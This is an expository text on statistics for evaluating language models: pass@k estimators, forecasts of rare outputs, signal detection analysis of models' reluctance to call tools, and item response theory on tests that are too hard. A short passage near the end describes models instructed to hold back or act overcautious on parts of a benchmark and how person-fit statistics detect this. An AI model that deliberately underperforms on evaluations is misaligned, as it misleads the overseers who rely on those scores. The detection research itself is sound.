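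Hu and colleagues then tried to predict the scores of the 2.4-billion-parameter models from the smaller ones. They assumed that the success rate follows the curve exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters, and estimated c and α from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they fitted each item separately, with some help from how well the models predicted the text of the correct answers, the forecast for HumanEval in one series was 5.987%. The actual figure was 5.990%, a miss of 0.05% in relative terms, which the paper's abstract highlights. But this was the best of four such forecasts. The worst, for a task of naming films from emoji, was 0.31% against an actual 0.26%, or about 19% too high. The method clearly picks up real differences between weak models, but one near-perfect forecast in four owes something to luck. (Whether such smooth curves undermine reports of suddenly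 emerging abilities is a separate dispute.)

PassUntil requires tasks that a model cannot pass by chance. On four-option questions, random guessing produces a pass after four attempts on average. Open questions can have the same problem when success rates are very low. In the film task, the scorer accepted any output that contained the title, so a model could pass by chance when the film had a name like *It*. Large and small models passed these items at similar rates. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 film items for this reason, and three of 50 items about dates because the model could copy the answer from the question.

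The cap on attempts also means that a score of zero can't rule out a very low success rate. On some tasks, the two smallest models had no successes in up to 100,000 attempts per item. Their true success rate on any one item could still be as high as about 0.003%.

There is also a bias in the estimate r/K. It is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the rate that makes the observed result most probable, but with r = 1 it is too high on average. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%. About once in 1,000 runs, the model succeeds on the first attempt and the estimate is 100%. Those rare runs alone contribute 0.1 percentage points to the average, which is as much as the whole true rate, and successes on the second, third and later attempts add more. The expected value of the estimate is

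−p ln(p) / (1 − p),

or about 0.0069 when p is 0.001, nearly seven times too high.

The bias also distorts comparisons, because it is proportionally larger at lower rates. If one model succeeds 0.1% of the time and another 0.001%, the true ratio is 100, but the expected estimates differ only by a factor of about 60. Averaging over many items doesn't help, since the bias has the same direction on each. The remedy is to wait for at least two successes and use

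(r − 1) / (K − 1),

which is correct on average if no cap interrupts the run. With r = 2 and the second success on attempt 2,001, the estimate is 1/2,000, or 0.05%. A single run remains very noisy, but the noise now averages out.

### At least one success in k attempts

PassUntil fixes the number of successes and counts the attempts. Programming benchmarks more often fix the number of attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an item with success rate p, this is

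pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The obvious way to estimate it is to put the observed success rate in place of p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which set out the now standard method, warns that this consistently gives too low a figure. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimates of p add less to the result than underestimates take away. The standard method instead counts combinations. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is

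1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of such choices that contain only failures. For example, if one of ten attempts succeeded, exactly half of all possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula would give 41%.

The estimate requires at least k recorded attempts, and it is 0 for every k if none of them succeeded. That zero is no stronger evidence than any other zero. Fifty failures at one task are still compatible with a success rate of 5.8%, and a model with that rate would have a 95% chance of solving the task at least once in 50 new attempts.

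High values of pass@k are also easy to mistake for competence. A model with a success rate of 0.1% has a pass@1,000 of 63%, but so does someone who guesses blindly among 1,000 possible answers. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that evaluators often use on models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A guesser who never repeats an answer would reach 100% in 1,000 attempts. The fair comparison is with a guesser who has the same number of attempts as the model and knows which answers are common. This matters for the debate over whether reinforcement learning adds ability, because researchers in that debate compare models at large k.

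A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its items, and the average success rate alone does not determine it. If every item has a success rate of 1%, pass@100 is 63%. If the model always solves one item in 100 and never solves the others, the average success rate is still 1%, but pass@100 is only 1%. Pass@k at large k depends on how many items have success rates close to zero, and a short test of those items produces only failures.

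### Forecasting successes too rare to observe

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, try to predict pass@k for more attempts than the evaluator can run. They assume that the items' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose the parameters that best fit the number of successes and attempts on each item, then calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. They also direct new attempts to the item with the fewest successes, because more data on easy items does little to improve predictions for large k.

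The researchers checked their forecasts against existing records of 10,000 attempts per item on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Their method, given much smaller samples, came closer to the recorded results than earlier methods did. The most common earlier method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic plot, often forecast success rates above 100%.

The forecasts depend on the assumed distribution. Kazdan and colleagues point out that even with unlimited data, their method converges on the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not match the real spread of difficulty. They also could not check success rates below about one in 10,000, and their theory excludes attempts in which the model learns from earlier failures. A beta distribution gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast of pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, even if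 the benchmark contains items that the model can never solve. An evaluator cannot use the method to show that a model would eventually solve an item, because the method already assumes that it would.

Another approach requires no observed success. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities gives the probability of any particular answer, so an evaluator with access to them can find that an answer has a one-in-a-million chance without generating a million answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate how likely a developer is to see harmful outputs once a model has far more users than testers. They measure the probability of a chosen harmful output for each of several hundred test prompts and take the ten highest values. After a logarithmic transformation, these values should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against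 the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to make a forecast for a much larger number of prompts.

Researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the misuse risk of 2024 models at 90,000 prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In tests that forecast the single most successful prompt, 72% were that close. The average error in these tests was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates give developers false reassurance.

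Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of one particular output may not reflect how often a model produces useful instructions. Hu and colleagues give reasons why this probability also fails to measure ability in general. A problem usually has many correct solutions, and a model can write even the same solution as different sequences of tokens. The probability of one reference answer is therefore only a lower limit on the success rate. For a long program, that limit may be far below the actual rate, so the method works best for short, fixed answers.

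### Partial credit for milestones

Evaluators can also lower the detection limit by dividing a long task into stages and giving credit for each. Suppose a task has four stages and the model has a 10% chance of completing each. It will complete the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. If the evaluator instead tests each stage separately, starting from a correct version of the work so far, 50 attempts per stage should produce about five successes at each. Multiplying the four success rates gives an estimate for the whole task from 200 short attempts.

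The multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that a model's chance of passing one stage does not depend on how it passed the others. If they are not independent, the product can be too high or too low. For example, a model may pass the first stage with tangled code that works but is hard to extend. It would then do worse at the second stage than it did when it started from the evaluator's clean version, and the product would be too high.

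The product of the stage averages will be too low if some tasks are easy at every stage and others are hard at every stage. Suppose the model has a 90% chance at every stage on half the tasks, and 10% on the rest. Its average at each stage is 50%, and the product over four stages is about 6%, but the model would complete about 33% of the tasks, nearly all of them easy ones. The evaluator can avoid this error by multiplying within each task before averaging across tasks, but that requires enough attempts at every stage of every task.

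The hardest stage also limits the model's overall success rate. Hu and colleagues show that if the success rate at each step of a task follows their curve, the overall rate rises quickly with model size while the easy steps improve, then only as fast as the hardest step allows. A total of milestone points can hide this limit. A model might earn 75% of the points on every task by completing the first three stages and never pass the last. If it failed the last stage in all 50 attempts, the 5.8% ceiling applies to its success rate on that stage, regardless of the points it earned earlier.

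## Sensitivity and response tendency in psychophysics

In chemistry, the analyst decides how high a reading must be before the laboratory reports a substance as present, but in a test of sight or hearing, the person being tested decides how strong an impression must be before reporting it. One observer says "yes" to the faintest impression of a light and another only when certain, so the weakest light each reports depends on caution as well as eyesight. Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, has methods for separating the two, and researchers now use them on language models.

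### The psychometric function

If an experimenter shows flashes of different strengths many times each, the share of "yes" answers rises with strength along an S-shaped curve. The threshold is the strength at which the curve passes a chosen level, usually halfway up. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write the curve as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β).

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter α moves F along the axis and so sets the threshold, while β sets the slope, or how quickly performance improves. The guess rate γ is the share of "yes" or correct answers when there is no stimulus, which is 50% if the observer must choose between two options. The lapse rate λ is how far the curve stays below 100% however strong the stimulus is, for instance because observers sometimes blink. Test designers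 fit similar curves to exam questions, with ability in place of stimulus strength.

Ignoring γ and λ shifts the estimated threshold. Suppose F is the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 10)/2)), so the true threshold is 10. An observer who says "yes" to 20% of the flashes they did not see will reach 50% "yes" answers at a strength of 9.0. An observer who never guesses but misses 20% of flashes at every strength through inattention will reach 50% at 11.0. Both have the same eyesight, but an experimenter who looks only for the 50% point will conclude that the guesser sees better.

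A single lapse can distort a fitted curve. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who chose between two options in six blocks of about 50 trials and made no errors at the strongest stimulus. On the last trial of that block, the observer blinks and guesses wrong, so the score there falls from 100% to 98%. If the experimenter has fixed λ at 0, the slope of the fitted curve drops from 1.045 to 0.560. The original curve made an error at that strength almost impossible, and the fitting procedure can only accommodate the error by flattening the whole curve. When λ may vary between 0 and 6%, the slope hardly changes, at 1.062. (The paper also has α jumping from 1.573 to 2.604 when λ is fixed, but the other figures for that curve imply about 1.60, so this looks like a misprint.)

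The highest lapse rate (λ) to allow for depends on the observer. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a 2026 study of vision, caps λ at 1%. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allows 10%, because elderly people and neurological patients may be less attentive. Experimenters can also add catch trials, which are so easy that an error suggests a lapse. In *Psychophysics with children*, most participants made no errors on 16 catch trials, and the others generally made one or two. But an error on an easy trial is not always a lapse, since the easiest stimulus in an experiment may still be too weak for some observers. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts only errors that would remain at any stimulus strength. Similarly, the easiest task in a test may still be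 too hard for a language model, so failing it is not necessarily a lapse.

### From a fixed threshold to graded evidence

On an older view, the threshold is a fixed barrier in the senses. A flash either crosses it and the observer sees it, or leaves no trace and any "yes" is a guess. Suppose the observer sees a share p of the flashes and guesses "yes" on a share g of the other trials. The hit rate H, which is the share of flashes that the observer reports, is then p + (1 − p)g. The false-alarm rate FA, the share of blank trials on which the observer says "yes", is g. Solving for p gives

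p = (H − FA) / (1 − FA),

which is the examiners' correction for guessing with the false-alarm rate in place of the chance level.

This view can be tested by giving observers a second choice. Suppose a flash appears in one of four time intervals and the observer picks the wrong one. If the flash left no trace, a second choice among the remaining three would be right one time in three. John Swets and colleagues reported in 1961 that second choices did clearly better than that, so a flash could leave some evidence even when the observer's first choice was wrong.

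David Green and Swets set out the alternative in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). In signal detection theory, every trial produces some amount of evidence, even a blank one, because the senses are noisy. The evidence on blank trials follows one bell curve, and the evidence on signal trials follows another, shifted upward. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion, which the observer can raise or lower. If both curves have the same spread, two formulas recover the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c from the hit and false-alarm rates:

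d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

The function z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

### Judges with the same sensitivity

Two judges with d′ = 1 see equal numbers of signal and blank trials. The first has c = 0, which puts the criterion half a standard deviation below the centre of the signal curve and gives 69% hits and 31% false alarms. The second has c = 1, so needs more evidence to report a signal, and has 31% hits and 7% false alarms. The first judge is right on 69% of trials and the second on 62%, so the second looks less able even though both receive equally good evidence.

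In two-alternative forced choice, each trial contains a signal and a blank, and the judge has to say which is the signal. The judge's criterion for reporting a signal no longer affects accuracy, because "neither" is not an allowed answer. The judge picks the one with more evidence. The signal's evidence minus the blank's has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For d′ = 1, that is 76%.

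| Criterion c (d′ = 1 in every row) | Hits | False alarms | Yes/no accuracy | Hits corrected for guessing | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 26% | 76% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.6% | 53% | 6% | 76% |

The correction for guessing does not help here because it assumes the fixed barrier. After the correction, the judge with c = 0 appears to detect nine times as many signals as the judge with c = 2.

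Reluctance can make a judge more accurate when signals are rare. If only one trial in ten contained a signal, the judge with c = 1 would be right 87% of the time and the judge with c = 0 still only 69%. A good judge therefore adjusts the criterion when told how common signals are. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this on six small open models and their assistant versions by asking whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock told the models in one prompt that 20% of the texts were AI-written and in another that 80% were. An ideal judge would shift the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 between the two prompts. The base models shifted by less, and most of the assistant versions by more.

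Forced choice removes reluctance but can introduce a preference for one position. Experimenters deal with this in people by randomising the order of the alternatives, but a model may have a much stronger preference. Laubrock asked one base model, OLMo 2, about short chat messages. It answered "AI" for 89% of them when the two answers were in one order and for none when the order was reversed. An evaluator who uses forced choice with a language model should therefore present each pair in both orders.

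### Language models deciding when to act

A model with access to tools must first make a yes/no decision about whether a request calls for one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give an example from When2Call, a benchmark in which some requests require a tool call and others don't. Two models from 2024, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, have almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of request), at 65% and 64%. But gemma-2-9b (criterion +0.76) rarely calls a tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini (criterion −0.64) calls one for most requests, including many where it shouldn't. To do better on this benchmark, gemma-2-9b has to call tools more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often, which the accuracy figures don't show.

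A criterion from When2Call depends on that benchmark's mix of examples, so Dong and colleagues built a test with a common scale. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule calculates the evidence for "yes" as the number of steps by which the tool brings the situation closer to normal. For a very dry room, two steps below normal, a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 and an industrial dehumidifier that removes three scores −3. In a dangerously wet room, three steps above normal, the same humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. A model must therefore consider the state of the room as well as what each tool does. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and gemma-4-31b, annotated the tools' properties and later took the test themselves, but the rule determined every correct answer.

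Dong and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the share of "yes" answers from each of 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The curve's slope is the model's sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is the criterion. Sensitivity mostly rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 0.58 for the one with 32 billion. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models that had well-determined criteria and answered without written reasoning, 18 were biased against answering "yes".

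This curve is a psychometric function without a guess rate or a lapse rate, and the answers do not follow it closely. The median share of "yes" answers is between 13% and 17% for harmful actions, jumps to 40% for actions that overshoot and leave things no better, and stays between 43% and 52% for helpful ones. The models' answers depend on whether an action helps or harms, but hardly on how much. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reaches 50%, although the fitted curve does. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of these criteria. Calculating c and d′ directly from hits and false alarms identifies the same models as reluctant.

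A model can also score as reluctant to act because it is biased toward the word "No". To check for this, the researchers reversed the question for 16 models so that "No" meant acting, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the models, the apparent reluctance was mostly this bias. The other 12 remained reluctant to act.

Sensitivity carried over to other tests better than the criterion did. Among 18 models, sensitivity on the new test correlated with d′ on three of four existing benchmarks, at 0.67 to 0.70, but not on the fourth. The criterion on the new test was unrelated to c on three of the four. For example, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini are both reluctant on the new test but have opposite tendencies on When2Call. The set of available answers may partly explain this. JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, had a criterion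 of −1.15 on When2Call when it only judged whether to call a tool, and +0.02 when it could also ask a question or decline. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's reluctance once and use the figure to correct its scores on other tests.

### Changing the criterion of a model

If the criterion and sensitivity are separate, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues first tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs. On When2Call, steering raised the share of requests for which Mistral-Small called a tool from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13. However, they considered only steering strengths that kept sensitivity (d′) within 25% of its original value, so we cannot conclude from this result alone that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly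 towards acting, but only four passed both checks for whether the chosen vector had a specific effect.

They then trained four models to imitate their own steered versions. In Qwen3-8B, the criterion on the new test fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while the slope went from 0.47 to 0.55. None of the four models showed a significant change in sensitivity. A further analysis ruled out changes larger than 0.12 in either direction for two of the models but was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small. The evidence from other benchmarks is stronger. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark they scored, and a measure of sensitivity that does not depend on the criterion stayed within 0.02 of its old value wherever they could calculate it.

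Accuracy on the new test rose by only one to five percentage points, because a new criterion mostly replaces missed opportunities with false alarms. On benchmarks where a model already acted too readily, accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell, in one case by about ten points. Training on the correct answers increased sensitivity and raised accuracy on the new test by 17 to 24 points, but the gain did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks.

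Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing the sampling temperature shifts only the criterion, using three small models from 2024 and 168,000 trials of factual questions. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion but also increased sensitivity, meaning how well the probability that a model gives its answer separates right answers from wrong ones. In one model, the chance that a random right answer had a higher probability than a random wrong one rose from 75% to 86%. Accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so the model had not become more knowledgeable. The comparison with a human observer fails because a person who becomes more cautious still sees the same flash, whereas a model at a different temperature may produce a different answer.

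A human check found that Cacioli's scorer also missed many correct answers, with a missed-match rate of 30.1%. Cacioli argues that this affects all temperatures equally because the models give the same wordy answers each time. This argument is hard to reconcile with the finding that temperature changes the answers.

### Limits of d′ and c

The formulas for d′ and c assume that evidence varies equally on signal and blank trials. But in Cacioli's data on language models, the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones in every condition, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.9. If the factor is 1.5 and the means of the two distributions of evidence are one standard deviation of the narrower distribution apart, a judge whose criterion is midway between them has an estimated d′ of 0.83. If the same judge raises the criterion by 1.5 of those standard deviations, the estimate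 rises to 1.33, even though the judge has become more cautious and not more sensitive. Evaluators can avoid this error by collecting graded confidence instead of a single yes or no, which lets them compare hits and false alarms at many criteria.

The estimates are also unstable when a model almost never says "yes", because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction, which Dong and colleagues use, adds half a case to the number of "yes" answers and one to the number of trials. With 50 signal and 50 blank trials, a model that never says "yes" then gets a d′ of 0. One hit raises it to 0.44, and a second to 0.68. With 200 blank trials instead of 50, a model that never says "yes" gets a d′ of 0.47, solely because of the correction. Such a model may have no sensitivity or an extremely high criterion, and these formulas cannot be used to determine which.

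d′ describes the answers a model gives, which may not use all the information inside it. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to separate AI-written chat messages from human ones. The probes' median d′ was 1.35, while the answers from Gemma 3 12B after post-training had a d′ of −0.81. Laubrock calculated the negative value from how strongly the model favoured "AI" for each message. A reluctance to say "AI" would lower that preference equally for all messages, so it could not have made d′ negative. If an evaluator used those preferences to pick the AI-written message from pairs of one AI-written and one human message, only about 28% of the choices would be right.

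## Item response theory on tests that are too hard

An experimenter studying vision can set the strength of each flash, but test designers have to infer a question's difficulty from the answers. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, on one scale. According to Livingston's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, many large testing programmes use it to build and score their tests, and AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks. The theory also quantifies how precisely a test measures each level of ability, and this precision is very poor when the test is far too hard for the test-taker.

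### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Each item has a curve that gives the probability P of a correct answer at each level of ability:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, in the same units. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises around b, and the guessing parameter c is the chance of success at very low ability. This c is unrelated to the criterion c in signal detection theory. The curve is a psychometric function without a lapse rate.

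The one-parameter model gives every item the same discrimination (here, a = 1) and sets c to 0, so items differ only in difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one three units below it has a 4.7% chance. In the two-parameter model, each item has its own a. With a = 1.5, the chance at three units below is only 1.1%. The three-parameter model adds c. If c is 25% and a is still 1.5, the chance is 62.5% when ability equals difficulty and 25.8% three units below. An item's c can differ from the random-guessing rate because it covers any success a weak model has for unintended reasons, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes.

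The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving some reference group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of −2 then means two standard deviations below that group's average.

### Estimating abilities from a table of answers

The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. Suppose we know that three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, with a = 1 and no guessing. A model passes the two easier items and fails the hardest. The maximum likelihood estimate of its ability is the θ that makes these answers most probable. In the one-parameter model, that is the θ at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, which is 2 here. At θ = 0.8,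 the model's probabilities of answering the three items correctly are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2.0, so the estimate is 0.8.

In the two-parameter model, each item counts in proportion to its discrimination (a), so two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates. For example, a test might have two items of difficulty 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. A model that passes only the first gets an ability estimate of +0.86, and one that passes only the second gets −0.86. *Position* (2025) warns that readers may misinterpret such differences. The weighting improves on raw accuracy if the second item is a poor question, but distorts the result if that item tests something important that the first doesn't.

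In practice, the item parameters are unknown too. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, start with rough values, then alternate between updating the abilities with the item parameters fixed and updating the item parameters with the abilities fixed, until the values settle. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, first fit the items by marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over a range of possible abilities. They then estimate each model's ability with the item parameters fixed.

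### How precision collapses at the floor

An item is informative if a small change in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success, compared with the random variation in the answer. Item information is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of a single answer, P(1 − P). Without guessing, the slope is aP(1 − P), so the information is

I = a²P(1 − P).

This is highest at P = 50%, where it equals a²/4, and approaches zero as P approaches zero. With guessing, the same calculation gives

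I = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))².

The total information from a test is the sum of the information from its items. The standard error of θ, the typical size of the error in its estimate, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

| 100 items with a = 1.5 | Chance of success per item | Information per item | Standard error of θ | Items needed for a standard error of 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
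| Difficulty equals ability, no guessing | 50% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 100 |
| 3 units too hard, no guessing | 1.1% | 0.024 | 0.64 | About 2,300 |
| 3 units too hard, 25% guessing | 25.8% | 0.0008 | 3.6 | About 72,000 |

Guessing reduces the test's information so much because the few correct answers that come from ability can't be told apart from lucky guesses. Without guessing, one correct answer in 100 is strong evidence that the model's ability isn't extremely low, but with guessing, the model's ability raises the expected score only from 25 to 25.8, a difference too small to detect given the random variation in lucky guesses. On a test that is already far too hard, each further unit of difficulty cuts the information by a factor of about 4.5 without guessing and about 20 with it. A standard error of 3.6 on a scale where the reference group has a standard deviation of 1 means that the test can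 hardly distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

These standard errors are approximations that work best when a model has a fair number of both right and wrong answers. In the second row of the table, the model has a 33% chance of getting all 100 items wrong, in which case the calculation fails.

### When every answer is wrong

If a model gets every item wrong, the maximum likelihood estimate of its ability θ is minus infinity. The likelihood of its answers is the product of 1 − P over all items, where P is the probability of a correct answer. Every term rises as θ falls, so a lower ability always fits better. In the two-parameter model, the slope of the log-likelihood is −Σ aP, where a is an item's discrimination. This slope is negative at every finite θ because a and P are both positive.

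With guessing, the same thing happens at scores above zero. If the 100 items are identical and c is 25%, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is minus infinity for any score of 25 or less. A model that guesses on every item scores 25 or less about 55% of the time, and the model in the third row of the table does so about 48% of the time.

Software can still report a number if it also uses a prior, which is an assumption about which abilities are plausible before any answers come in. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate is then the θ that maximises the log-likelihood minus θ²/2. For a model with every answer wrong, this means solving

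θ = −Σ aP(θ).

The solution is finite but depends heavily on the prior. The table gives the solution for 100 items with a = 1.5, no guessing and every answer wrong.

| Difficulty of every item | Reported ability, prior standard deviation 1 | Reported ability, prior standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.67 | −3.44 |
| 3 | −0.64 | −1.16 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −0.23 |

With a bell-curve prior on ability θ centred on 0, a model that fails every item on an extremely hard test gets an ability estimate close to the average. This is reasonable given how little the result reveals, since almost any model would fail such a test, but it is misleading in a ranking that doesn't show the uncertainty. A penalty proportional to θ² has the same effect because it is mathematically the same as this prior.

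Another option is to leave such models out. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 80 open models on four sets of mathematics problems and excluded those that answered nothing correctly. This keeps the fitting stable, but it leaves the weakest models without a reported ability estimate.

Items that every model fails create the same problem in the columns of the table, because their estimated difficulty goes to plus infinity. In a study of eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed unanswered items and items on which all models had the same result, leaving 5,067 of 5,255 items. On a capability test, that step would discard the items that might later separate stronger models.

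Person-fit statistics, the theory's check for odd behaviour, also miss an all-wrong pattern. They flag test-takers who fail easy items but pass hard ones, which can reveal a model that holds back on some questions. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be overcautious on only part of a benchmark, the statistic detected at least 80% of these cases with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But a model that fails every item has the same results as one with very low ability. To detect a model that changes its behaviour on every item, the researchers had to compare its ability with an earlier estimate.

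### Easier items and adaptive tests

The simplest remedy is to add easier items with known difficulties to anchor the scale. With a = 1.5 and no guessing, five items that match the model's ability provide more information than 100 items that are three units too hard. If all the items allow 25% guessing, one matching item provides about four times as much information as all 100 hard ones combined. Adding 20 matching items to the 100 hard ones in the second row of the earlier table would reduce the standard error from 0.64 to 0.27.

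Easier items give a better estimate of θ, but they provide little direct evidence about rare successes on the hard items. If θ is three units below the hard items' difficulty, the item response model predicts a success rate of 1.1%, but this prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Checking it directly requires many attempts at the hard items.

An evaluator who doesn't know a model's level in advance can use adaptive testing. The program estimates θ from the answers so far, picks the unused item with the most information at that θ, and repeats. A wrong answer lowers the estimate, so the next item tends to be easier. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models, then tested versions of six others saved at different points in training. With ten items per benchmark, adaptive testing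 predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method that uses a fixed set of items. It also made measured progress during training much less erratic.

Adaptive testing doesn't solve this problem if every item in the pool is too hard. If the easiest item is three units too hard, the test has to use items as uninformative as those in the example. Adaptive testing also tends to select items whose discrimination is overestimated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and found the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. When the researchers used priors to limit extreme values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. For items near a model's level, the standard error is inversely proportional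 to discrimination (a), so an evaluator who trusted the estimates made without priors would report standard errors roughly a third of their true size.

### Partial credit and answer probabilities

An evaluator can get more information from each answer instead of adding items. The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, allows an item to have several levels of success, each with its own difficulty. The probability of reaching at least a given level follows the two-parameter curve. Suppose each of 100 tasks has four levels with difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a = 1.5. For a model with θ = 0, marking only full success gives a standard error of 0.64, while recording the level it reached gives 0.13. This helps only if the early levels require the same ability as the last one. If they only require the model to read a file or follow a format, the estimate will be precise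 but describe a different skill.

Takayama and Shimizu use the probabilities behind multiple-choice answers. Some evaluation systems report how much probability a model gives to each option. The researchers rescale these so that they add up to 1, and enter the probability of the correct option in place of a 1 or 0. A model that gives 30% to the right answer and 40% to a wrong one scores 0 if it always picks the most probable option, but it scores 0.3 here. Its estimated ability is the θ that solves

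Σ aq = Σ aP(θ),

where q is the probability of the correct option on each item. Every q is normally above zero, so the equation has a finite solution even if the model's first choice is wrong every time.

A model can get a finite ability estimate by guessing alone. If it spreads its probability evenly over four options, it scores 0.25 on every item. Because the method has no guessing parameter, it gives this model the same ability estimate as one with a real 25% chance of producing each correct answer.

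The method can combine data from models that report probabilities with data from models whose answers are scored only as right or wrong. In simulations that started with 100 models of the second kind, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the estimates of the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 without them. Adding right-or-wrong scores to a set of probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method weights both kinds of data equally although the scores are noisier. Takayama and Shimizu chose how much noise to add to the simulated probabilities, so the size of these effects may differ for real models.

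They also applied the method to 6,544 entries from two public leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. For the 22 models on both leaderboards, ability estimates tended to be higher when based on right-or-wrong answers than when based on probabilities. One reason is that a model that assigns the right option a 60% probability scores 0.6 by probability, but 1 if it picks the most probable option. The method assumes that both kinds of scores have the same average at a given ability, which evidently wasn't true here. Its use is also limited because some companies don't reveal probabilities, and because reasoning systems work through intermediate steps, so there is no single next-token probability for the answer.

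Xu and colleagues add another kind of evidence, the length of a model's written reasoning. On all four sets of problems, models with greater ability tended to write more before answering, and the correlation was stronger on harder sets. With a standard bell-curve prior, the precision of θ (1 divided by its variance) is

1/(1 − ρ²) + item information,

where ρ is the correlation between ability and the tendency to write briefly. With ρ = −0.8, the first term rises from 1 to 2.8, which matters most when the items provide little information. But this evidence comes from a pattern across models, so a long-winded model that gets everything wrong would receive a higher estimate than a terse one that does the same.

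### The same problem on easy tests

Precision also falls sharply when a test is too easy. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12 language models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items and found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024, had abilities well above 3.0. Guessing does less harm on a test that is too easy than on one that is too hard. With 100 items of a = 1.5, 25% guessing raises the standard error from 0.64 to 0.74 when the items are three units too easy, and to 3.6 when they are three units too hard.

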